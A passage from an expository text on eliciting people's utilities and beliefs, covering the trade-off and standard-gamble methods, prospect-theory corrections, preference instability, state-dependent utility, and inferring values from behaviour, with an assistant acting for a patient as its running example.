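Both methods assume that the patient treats a 90% chance as a 90% chance. Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method for people who don't, or who have no probabilities to work with. They tried it on 54 students and junior doctors, who imagined having one of two diseases that nobody could tell apart and choosing between two operations. After the common operation, they would live another 5 years if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. After the new operation, they would live another 2 years with disease 1 and Y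 years with disease 2. The participants stated the Y that would make the two operations equally good.

Call that answer x₁, and let q be the participant's probability of having disease 2. Then

q × u(x₁) + (1 − q) × u(2) = q × u(6) + (1 − q) × u(5)

which rearranges to

q × (u(x₁) − u(6)) = (1 − q) × (u(5) − u(2))

This equation can't be solved, since both q and the utilities are unknown. But the questioner then asks the same question again with x₁ in place of the 6 years, and gets a second answer, x₂:

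q × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = (1 − q) × (u(5) − u(2))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal, and q cancels:

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6)

The step from 6 years to x₁ is worth as much to the participant as the step from x₁ to x₂. The questioner never learns q and doesn't need to, because q only has to be above zero and stay the same across questions. Even a description such as "you probably have disease 2" would be enough. Most participants asked for the probabilities, but they learned only that about 66% of the older people who usually get these symptoms have disease 1, and that the figure is probably lower for young people.

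The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Starting from 6 years, the steps are 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years. Since each step adds the same utility, these people valued a year added to a long life less than a year added to a short one.

The method needs one extra question, because the first answer is useful only when compared with a second. Each question is also harder, since the person must compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing. Errors accumulate because each answer is used in the next question. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth value is about three times the error in the first. The questioner also can't choose the value at which the chain of answers ends. Wakker and Deneffe lost four participants because no number of years would have satisfied them in the last question, in addition to nine who gave incomplete or contradictory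 answers or none at all. Some people also take a shortcut and add the same number of years each time.

But the trade-off method is easy to check. The questioner can replace the 5 and 2 years with another pair, and the steps that were equal before should stay equal. If they don't, Wakker and Deneffe would have the person look at the conflicting answers and decide which to change.

### Why the methods disagree

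Someone who maximised expected utility would give matching answers under all three methods, but Wakker and Deneffe's participants did not. In the table, 6 years has a utility of 0 and each participant's last trade-off answer has a utility of 1. The standard-gamble column comes from 20 of the participants, and the other columns come from 41.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Years with that utility, trade-off method | Years with that utility, certainty equivalent | Utility of the trade-off years, standard gamble |
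|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.88 |

The certainty equivalents were a little low and the standard-gamble utilities were much too high. In a second experiment about money, the certainty equivalents no longer differed significantly from the trade-off answers, but the standard gamble still gave higher utilities (0.36, 0.56 and 0.79).

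Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk, offers two explanations. The first is that people overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman proposed replacing a probability p with the weight

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

and in 1992 estimated a median g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 90% chance of a gain counts as only 71%, and a 10% chance of a loss counts as 17%. The second explanation is loss aversion. A loss weighs more than an equal gain, by a factor that Tversky and Kahneman put at 2.25.

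Whether an outcome is a gain or a loss depends on the starting point. In a standard gamble, people seem to treat the sure outcome as something they already have, so recovery is a gain and death a loss. The patient then demands a high probability of recovery because she underweights her chance of recovery, overweights her chance of death, and minds the loss more than she would enjoy the gain. With a certainty equivalent, people seem to treat death as the starting point, so every outcome is a gain and only the probability weighting distorts the answer. If our patient weights probabilities in the usual way, the 12 years she judged as good as an even gamble have a utility of about 0.42 instead of 0.5.

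Wakker and Deneffe add that people pay more attention to whichever quantity they are asked to state. The standard gamble asks for a probability, which makes the risk more prominent and could raise the measured utilities further.

The trade-off method avoids the weighting problem because, if a participant replaces q and 1 − q with distorted weights, those weights cancel in the same way. Wakker and Deneffe show that this holds under prospect theory as long as all the outcomes are gains (or all are losses) and the same disease is the better one to have throughout.

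### Correcting a standard gamble

A questioner who has only a standard-gamble answer could try to correct the distortion. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes doing this when the questioner can't go back to the person and resolve the inconsistencies with them.

Take life with the condition, worth u, as the starting point. Recovery is then a gain of 1 − u and death a loss of u. Write w+ for the weighting of gains, w− for the weighting of losses, and L for loss aversion. If the patient is indifferent at probability p, the gain and the loss must balance:

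w+(p) × (1 − u) = L × w−(1 − p) × u

and therefore

u = w+(p) / (w+(p) + L × w−(1 − p))

If there is no distortion and L is 1, this reduces to u = p.

Suppose our patient had said 0.90 in the standard gamble, instead of the 0.7 we have used so far. With the usual parameters, w+(0.90) is about 0.712 and w−(0.10) is about 0.170, so

u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65

If the operation succeeds with probability 0.85, an assistant that used her stated utility of 0.90 would advise against it, while one that used the corrected 0.65 would advise having it. Both distortions contribute to the difference. Correcting only for probability weighting gives 0.81, and correcting only for loss aversion gives 0.80.

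Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested the correction by asking the same people for standard gambles and certainty equivalents. According to their published data, 48 participants remained after the exclusion of two who refused to make trade-offs and one other. The two methods gave systematically different utilities before correction, but the discrepancy disappeared after correction with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. This is encouraging because nobody had fitted those parameters to these participants, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

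A broader test was less favourable. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, questioned 65 economics students in Murcia in five sessions at least a week apart, using a different method each time. One imaginary health state involved moderate pain and anxiety and some trouble with walking and washing. In the standard gamble, the median utility of 24 years in this state was 0.68. In another method, both options were risky. The students gave the chance r of 24 healthy years that they considered as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the impaired state, with death as the alternative in each case. The median r was 0.17, which implies a utility of 0.17 / 0.35, or 0.49.

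Correcting with the usual parameters changes the 0.68 to about 0.40 and, if death is the starting point in the second question, the 0.49 to about 0.70. The correction then reverses the gap and widens it from 0.19 to about 0.30.

Comparing the five methods in pairs, for two health states and three lengths of life, gave 60 comparisons. Under expected utility, 44 of these showed a significant difference, and 33 still did after correction with the usual parameters. With parameters fitted to the students, the number fell to 15, though those parameters were chosen to make the methods agree. The correction helped mainly when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, it did no better than expected utility, perhaps because these students overweighted small chances less than most people do.

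The fitted parameters also show how uncertain the 0.65 is. If we put the study's median values into the formula, the patient's 0.90 becomes anything from 0.74 to 0.88, depending on which health state and length of life the values come from. At 0.88, the assistant would again decline an operation with an 85% chance of success. Medians also don't describe every patient. A patient who thinks carefully about probabilities and really values her present life at 0.90 would still have her answer cut to 0.65.

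*The predictive validity of prospect theory* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades, 2009) tested which utilities best predicted people's other choices. Utilities calculated with prospect theory did significantly better than those calculated with expected utility for decisions involving risk, but not for decisions about outcomes at different times. The study advises against using the standard gamble to value health. An assistant could avoid some violations of expected utility by making both options risky, since most of them appear when one option is certain.

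Inferring utilities from behaviour instead of answers doesn't remove the problem. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) developed algorithms that infer a person's attitude to risk from their behaviour. They prove that behaviour in one environment fits many utility curves, some of which would mispredict the person's behaviour elsewhere, and that observing the person in several environments helps. But their model assumes that the person maximises expected utility using the correct probabilities, so if our patient overweights small risks, the algorithms would attribute this to her utility.

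### Asking the same person again

Besides giving different answers to different questions, people can give different answers to the same question on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life each patient would gain, how many dependents they had and, in one study, their past crimes. Participants chose between whole options, but researchers use such choices to estimate how much weight a person gives each feature, and sometimes to train systems that make the same kind of choice.

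The group recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who had answered enough questions. Each person could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session with the layout changed. Three of these were meant to be easy, and participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three were meant to divide people. In their summary, Boerstler and colleagues say participants changed their answers on controversial pairs about 10 to 18% of the time. The averages for individual pairs are somewhat lower, at roughly 5 to 10% in the first study, where only one of the three pairs proved controversial, and 12 to 14% in the second.

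These figures understate the risk of asking only once, because they measure how often someone departed from their own most common answer. If a person chooses patient A with 86% probability each time they are asked, independently of their earlier answers, any two of their answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In the second study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were least consistent when the weights estimated from all their answers gave the two patients similar scores. Asking participants to confirm each choice didn't help much, since they went back less than 2% of the time for every repeated pair.

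A later and much larger study by the same group, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The patients now differed on up to eight features. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more conflicting considerations. The study also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

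Unstable answers affect any system trained on them. A model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. In three of four tests, its predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time.

Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, but it is hard to tell why. They may have been getting tired, in which case a system should prefer their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't include the person's reasons.

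Interviews can capture some of those reasons, but they can also change the answers. In an earlier study by the group, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another began to treat the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

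### Whether there is a value to find

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. The main evidence is that logically equivalent questions can produce opposite rankings. For instance, people choosing between two bets often pick the one that is more likely to win but set a higher selling price on the one with the bigger prize. If the ranking depends on the question, it is unclear which ranking is the person's own. Baruch Fischhoff similarly argues that people may not yet know what they want when an issue is complex and unfamiliar. This may apply to patients asked to compare life with a chronic condition to a gamble on death, since most have never had to make that comparison.

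Correcting an answer, by contrast, assumes that there is a right answer behind the one the person gave. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses the 2001 correction as one of its examples. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The physician fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the probability weighting and loss aversion, and acts on what is left. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats the patient as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and nobody has explained how that inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

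A well-known experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty. Students who had just been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Loss aversion explains the gap, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low. In other cases, it is reasonable to call a choice a mistake, such as when two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing. But there is no such outside standard for how much a mug, or a life with chronic pain, should be worth to someone.

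The objection is stronger against correcting for loss aversion than against correcting the probabilities. If the patient treats a 10% chance of death as though it were 17%, she has a fact wrong, and would presumably want an assistant to get it right. But she may also care more about keeping the life she has than about gaining a better one, and stand by this after thinking it over. If so, loss aversion is one of her values, and a formula that removes it removes part of what she wants. Correcting only the probabilities would lower her threshold from 0.90 to 0.81. An operation with an 85% chance of success would then be worth having, but one with a 75% chance would not. The full correction would recommend both.

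Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, a corrected utility can be part of a consistent set of attitudes against which we judge the patient's actual ones, even if no hidden reasoner inside her already holds it. This makes the practice less mysterious, but more than one consistent set may exist. The patient could restore consistency by lowering her 0.90 or by changing her other answers to match it, and the assistant can't choose between these on grounds of consistency alone.

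Another reply is to accept that people construct their values and help them do it well. Decision analysts usually work this way. Wakker and Deneffe want the analyst to show clients where their answers conflict and let them resolve the conflict, and they cite evidence that clients find the process more acceptable this way. If our patient says 0.90 in a standard gamble but her other answers imply 0.70, the questioner can explain what each number would mean for the operation and ask which she would stand by. Her final answer may be new, but she will have reached it knowing about the conflict and what depends on it.

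A questioner who helps someone form a value can also push them towards a particular one, especially if the questioner only calls answers inconsistent when they conflict with the questioner's preferred theory. A person may also want to keep two answers that conflict with each other.

### Correcting an answer without asking again

These views matter most when the patient can no longer answer. If she had a definite utility before anyone asked, and the standard gamble measured it badly, the corrected number is an estimate of that utility. The assistant should use it if it is likely to be closer than the raw answer, while allowing for the wide range of plausible parameters. The 2001 experiment gives some support for using the correction, but the 2005 study gives reasons not to trust any single corrected figure.

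If she constructed the 0.90 in response to the question, there is no earlier 0.65 to recover. She might have said 0.65 in response to a different question, but she would have constructed that answer too. If the assistant corrects the 0.90, it or its designers are deciding which of her possible answers to follow. Leaving the 0.90 alone is also a decision, because it favors her answer to whichever question someone happened to ask.

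Correcting the patient's answer is particularly uncomfortable in the case of the operation, because the standard gamble closely resembles her real choice. If she answers 0.90, she has more or less said that she would refuse an operation with an 85% chance of success. An assistant that corrects her answer and consents on her behalf is overruling her on almost the exact case she considered. It might be right to do so if she misjudged what a 10% risk amounts to, but it should not describe the result as simply what she wanted.

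In many cases the assistant won't have to settle the matter. If the operation has a 95% chance of success, utilities of 0.65, 0.81 and 0.90 all favour it, and if the chance is 50%, they all count against it. The choice depends on how the assistant treats her answer only when the chance is between 65% and 90%. If she is awake, the assistant should show her the conflict and ask again. If she might later be unable to answer, it should ask her more than one kind of question beforehand, and ask whether she would want anyone to correct her answers.

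## Telling beliefs apart from values in a person's choices

When a patient can no longer answer questions, her past choices may be the best evidence an assistant has of what she believes and wants. Many systems already learn from choices, because people make them constantly and don't have to be interviewed. But each choice depends on both a belief and a value, and very different pairs of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same choices.

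### The wife's bets

The standard example comes from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. In the version in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), a man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness. His wife privately believes he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him, so her utility for money is state-dependent.

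Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, and two dollars are always worth twice as much as one. Someone offers her a bet that pays W dollars if he recovers and costs her $1 if he doesn't. If we count a dollar as one unit of utility when he stays paralysed, the bet is worth

0.1 × 3 × W − 0.9 × 1

to her, which is positive when W is more than 3. An observer sees her turn down every bet that pays less than 3 to 1 and accept every bet that pays more. A person who valued money equally in both cases would bet this way if she thought recovery had a 25% chance, because 0.25 × W − 0.75 also becomes positive at 3. The observer concludes that she believes 25%.

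Watching more bets won't correct the mistake. Let p be her probability of recovery, and let U₁ and U₀ be the utilities of what an option gives her if he recovers and if he doesn't. Now take any other probability q between 0 and 1, multiply U₁ by p / q, and multiply U₀ by (1 − p) / (1 − q). Then

q × (p / q) × U₁ + (1 − q) × ((1 − p) / (1 − q)) × U₀ = p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₀

Every option keeps the same expected utility, so every choice stays the same. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.25, the multipliers are 0.4 and 1.2. They change her values for a dollar in the two states from 3 and 1 to 1.2 and 1.2, and the change in probability now accounts for the original difference in value.

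Economists call this the identification problem. The usual response, which Savage built into his own theory, is to assume that a given prize is worth the same in every state. There is then only one probability that fits the choices, but for the wife it is the wrong one. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, and said he would live with it "until something better comes along". (Ramsey's procedure gets started without this assumption by using an event that the subject doesn't care about.)

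The error can be much larger than 15 percentage points. Tsakas has the wife offer at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. The usual reading is that she is 90% sure he will recover, when she actually believes the chance is 10%. Her offer fits that belief only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he stays paralysed. Another wife might need money more if her husband stayed paralysed, to pay for his care, and her bets would make her seem more pessimistic than she is.

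### When the wrong split does harm

Some decision theorists have regarded this as harmless because they see equal utilities across states as only a convenient way to write down a person's preferences. The 25% may not be what the wife believes, but it correctly predicts which bets she will take. Some of these theorists also doubt that she has any "actual" belief beyond what her preferences determine.

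They are right about prediction. The table gives three descriptions of the wife that fit all her bets equally well and shows what each implies once somebody changes the probability.

| Her chance of recovery | Worth of $1 if he recovers, compared with $1 if he doesn't | Smallest win she needs to risk $1 | Smallest win she needs if the chance becomes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | 3 | $3 | $0.50 |
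| 25% | 1 | $3 | $1.50 |
| 50% | 1/3 | $3 | $4.50 |

Suppose a specialist examines the husband and puts his chance of recovery at 40%. An assistant that bets on the wife's behalf replaces her supposed 25% with this forecast and keeps the utilities it inferred. When someone offers an even one-dollar bet that he will recover, the assistant calculates 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 and refuses. With her real utilities, the bet is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she should take it. An even bet is worth taking for her when the chance of recovery is above 25%, but the assistant accepts only above 50%, so it wrongly refuses whenever the forecast falls between the two.

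The assistant would have avoided this error if it had treated the examination as evidence to combine with her belief. Evidence that raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by 6, from 1:9 to 6:9. The same evidence would raise the mistaken 25% to 67%, from odds of 1:3 to 6:3. The assistant would then take the even bet, because the errors in the probability and the utilities would still cancel out. But forecasts usually come as final probabilities, not as evidence to combine with an earlier belief, and being able to substitute a better probability was the main reason for separating beliefs from utilities.

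The two errors also stop cancelling when someone uses the probability for another purpose. Tsakas imagines that the husband's employer relies on the wife's opinion and will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%. Her probability appears to be 90%, so the employer would extend it. An assistant could make a similar mistake by combining a probability inferred from her bets with a utility it got by asking her. Suppose she should put off adapting the house for a wheelchair only if his chance of recovery is above 20%. Using the 25% inferred from her bets, the assistant would advise her to wait, even though she should start now given her actual belief of 10%.

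### Why paying for accuracy doesn't help

The payment schemes that economists use to encourage honest answers have the same problem, since choosing an answer amounts to choosing a bet. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the wife picks the report r that maximises

0.1 × 3 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.9 × 1 × [1 − r²]

Her best report is 0.25. Paying her in lottery tickets or comparing the event with a wheel gives the same result, because winning the prize is still worth three times as much if he recovers. A prize that she wins if he recovers is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to her. If she instead wins the prize when a wheel with a blue fraction c lands on blue, it is worth c × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 1.2c, so she is indifferent when c is 0.25.

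No payment scheme can ensure that people report their true beliefs whatever their utilities are, and Tsakas gives a short proof. Two people can have different beliefs but make all the same choices, because the difference in their utilities offsets the difference in their beliefs. Offered the same menu of payments, they will choose the same report, which can't be the true belief of both.

Asking a plain question without payment avoids the trouble with money and may well be the better choice for the wife. But people with a stake in an event can have other reasons to distort their answers. In *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), Tsakas lists self-image, a wish to seem truthful, and "cheerleading" for one's own side. Democrats and Republicans, for instance, give very different probabilities for who will win an election, and it is hard to know how much of the gap is real disagreement.

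Tsakas's 2021 paper also offers a check that takes only one more question. It requires something the questioner could do that would clearly make the event more likely, such as giving money to a candidate's campaign. For the wife, suppose it is an extra treatment for her husband. After she has reported 25%, the questioner offers her a choice of two coin tosses:

- Heads brings her both a cash prize and the treatment, and tails brings neither.
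- Heads brings only the prize, and tails brings only the treatment.

Either toss gives her a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of the treatment, so the tosses differ only in whether the two come together. If the treatment would raise his chances from 10% to 30%, a dollar is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 to her with the treatment and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 without it. She therefore prefers to get them together, which shows that her 25% was too high. If she had preferred to get them separately, it would have been too low, and if she had been indifferent, it would have been honest.

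The check shows the direction of the error but not its size. It also has to be an offer the questioner can honour, which is easier to arrange with a campaign donation than with a husband's treatment, since few people would want to decide that by tossing a coin.

### Measuring the belief through a proxy

Tsakas (2026), in *Belief Identification by Proxy*, recovers the belief itself by asking about a second event, the proxy, instead. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which one he gets. The questioner asks her how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't.

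The questioner can safely pay her for accurate answers to these questions. The payment for the first depends on whether he had the placebo, but she collects it only if he recovers. The factor of three therefore multiplies every possible payment and doesn't change her best answer. The second question works the same way, except that she collects the payment only if he stays paralysed.

Say she answers 0.25 and 0.5625. Let x be her overall chance that he recovers during the trial, when she doesn't know which treatment he had. Her two answers have to average out to the 50% chance of a placebo:

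0.25 × x + 0.5625 × (1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.2. The chance that he has the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since half of all patients get the placebo, his chance of recovery if he gets it is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. A placebo does nothing for him, so she also thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering without the trial. The same steps show that she thinks he has a 30% chance with the drug.

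The questioner can now work out her utilities too. She bets as though the odds of recovery were 1:3, but she believes they are 1:9, so a dollar must be worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. An assistant with these numbers would handle the specialist's 40% correctly.

The method depends mainly on the assumption that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he had the drug or the placebo. This would be false if the drug had lasting side effects, or if she would feel bitter about a placebo if he didn't recover. Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't test this assumption, just as they can't test the usual one that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. The advantage is that the questioner can look at the problem first and then pick a proxy for which the assumption is believable. Tsakas compares this to the way econometricians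 choose an instrumental variable to get round a flaw in their data.

She also has to know the odds that the husband gets the placebo and think that the drug makes some difference. The husband must not know he is in a trial, because the hope of a cure could affect his recovery. The proxy must have at least as many possible results as the event, so drug or placebo would not be enough if the husband had three possible outcomes.

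When no trial is available, the questioner can use evidence that may be worthless. The questioner might tell the wife that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. The questioner then asks how likely it is that the doctor was a charlatan if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. The charlatan serves as the placebo, because a worthless prediction would not change her belief. This is easy to arrange, but what the questioner tells her has to be true.

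A practical weakness is that small errors in the wife's answers can cause larger errors in the belief inferred from them. She would probably round an answer like 0.5625. If she rounds it to 0.55, her belief comes out as 8%, and if she rounds it to 0.6, it comes out as 14%. Rounding matters less when the proxy has a bigger effect. In Tsakas's 2022 example, the drug raises the husband's chances to 70% and her answers are 0.125 and 0.75. Changing the 0.75 to 0.7 or 0.8 moves the result only to about 9% or 11%. The questions are also hard, since they ask her to reason backwards from the outcome to the treatment. Tsakas assumes that she does this correctly, as probability theory requires, and suggests using extra questions to measure and correct her errors if she doesn't.

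The economist Robin Hanson proposed another solution. Before learning anything relevant, the participants play an insurance game whose prizes are lottery tickets. If they play it as game theory predicts, they afterwards treat a ticket as though it were worth the same whichever event occurs, so a scoring rule paid in tickets works as intended.

However, Hanson's method is meant to recover what a person would believe if she had started from a known common starting point, or prior, and then added her private information, which may differ from what she actually believes. Suppose the common prior is a 20% chance of recovery, and the wife has noticed signs that double the odds. The method would give 33%, even if she had started out much more pessimistic and now believes 10%. The 33% is more useful to an employer or investor who wants her information, but an assistant that has to act on her beliefs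 needs the 10%. Timing is also a problem, because she would have had to play the game before she knew anything about her husband's illness.

### When the person also makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the wife is perfectly rational, meaning that she weighs her chances correctly and always takes the better option. Real people don't always do this, so their mistakes are a third unknown, alongside their beliefs and values. If she turns down a good bet, she may doubt that her husband will recover, she may not care about the money, or she may have miscalculated.

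Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, is enough to determine what a person values. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone's behaviour and tries to infer a reward function, a list of how much the person values each action in each situation. They generously assume that the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The system must then split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the person's values into actions, and it contains all of their biases and mistakes.

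Without further assumptions, a person's choices are consistent with any values. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour, even if that planner simply ignores the reward function. An observer that picks a reward function and acts on it may therefore do great harm. Whatever the observer does, the person might have a reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

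When many explanations fit a person's behaviour, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the wife wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Each requires little more than a description of her behaviour, which every correct explanation has to reproduce.

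Her behaviour also fits an explanation that reverses all her true values and reverses her reasoning, so that she pursues the opposite of what she wants. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule this one out, because the two reversals add almost nothing to the length of the program. A program that picks the option with the highest score is no shorter than one that picks the option with the lowest, and nothing in the program shows whether the scores measure what she wants or what she wants to avoid.

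This problem is worse than the freedom to choose the zero and unit of a utility scale, which never affects a decision. It is also worse than the ordinary shortage of data in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer can reduce that shortage by watching a rational person in more environments, but this problem remains even when the observer has seen all of the person's choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation of a person's choices we would call reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle disputed questions, including what counts as a mistake.

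Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to have proved this step, which is the weakest part of their argument. The shortest description of everything a person does might turn out to consist of her real values and the way she really reasons. The true explanation would then be only about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity still wouldn't be enough to identify it. The results also depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

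They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which values are plausible and what counts as reasoning well. People evidently have some, since we judge each other's desires and mistakes all the time and often agree, which we couldn't do from observation alone.

The argument also applies to asking the wife directly, because her answers are behaviour too. They count as evidence of her beliefs and values only if we assume she understands the question and tries to answer truthfully. This is a much weaker and more believable assumption than perfect rationality, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on it completely. People's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

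### Building the mistakes into the model

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to list the mistakes a person might make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already done this for false beliefs and temptation. In one of their simulations, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat in a small grid of streets. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, which suggests that she gave in to temptation rather than planning to get donuts.

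Evans and colleagues explain this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1 / (1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, since the $110 counts for only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Alice likewise prefers the café from a distance but prefers donuts at the door of the donut shop. She is "naive" because she didn't predict this change. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes, Beth, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

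The algorithm covers many possible people, each with a combination of utilities, beliefs about which shops are open, strength of discounting, amount of random error, and naivety or sophistication. It calculates how likely each of them would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each person is given that route. When Beth's long route leads past a noodle shop that is closed, a second possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and wrongly believed the shop was open. Both explanations fit the route, so the algorithm assigns a probability to each.

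In another test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. An algorithm that allowed only for random error inferred that the person preferred donuts. One that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because they had taken a detour to avoid the donut shop on the way there. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

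Those figures are close to an even split, so they are better evidence that the walks are ambiguous than that the algorithm found the right answer. The comparison also shows only that the algorithm reasons somewhat as people do. Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences to check the algorithm's answers against, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

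The approach avoids the absurd explanations by leaving them off the list. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite it as earlier work. Every hypothetical person the algorithm considers tends to choose what seems better to them, so none pursues the opposite of what they want. This is a sensible normative assumption. The risk is that a real person makes a kind of mistake missing from the list, which the algorithm then has to explain as something else.

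### How much the choices tell us in practice

Even when a model is correct and its assumptions determine both beliefs and utilities, inferring them may take an impractical number of choices. Helzner tested this in 2026 with simulated decision-makers whose beliefs and utilities were set in advance. Each outcome had the same utility whatever else happened, so the wife's problem did not arise. The decision-makers chose options with higher expected utility more often, but not always.

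When the odds are unknown, a person's choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through the expected utility of each option, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. Choices with stated odds, such as a lottery with a 30% chance of the best prize, should help, because the analyst knows the probabilities and has to find only the utilities. Helzner proves that such choices are enough to determine the utilities, provided that the lotteries differ in enough ways and the number of choices is unlimited.

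With a realistic number of choices, including some with known odds hardly helped to estimate the utilities. Helzner compared 50 choices with unknown odds to a set of 50 in which 25 had known odds, and repeated the comparison 100 times. The known odds narrowed the intervals for the utilities by about 0.8%, and the average error of the estimates showed no statistically significant change.

A common way to check a statistical model is to test whether its intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In Helzner's simulations they did, but they were too wide to be of much use. Because the check was applied to each number separately, it couldn't show that errors in the beliefs were making up for errors in the utilities. An analyst also has to examine how much the data have narrowed the intervals and whether beliefs and utilities can still trade off against each other.

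In some designs, more data wouldn't help. When Helzner applied the method to the choices of language models, the beliefs had at least 64 free parameters, but the choices could determine at most 29 combinations of them.

The 0.8% is not a reason to avoid asking a careful person about known odds. Helzner's simulated decision-makers were mostly very erratic. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, a typical one would pick the better of two options with expected utilities 0.3 apart only about 57% of the time. A patient who thinks about each question should reveal more with each answer. Helzner also did not try to choose informative lotteries, and suggests that future work offer a choice between a middling outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. This is a standard gamble with the probability fixed at one half.

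## Deciding which question to ask next and when to stop

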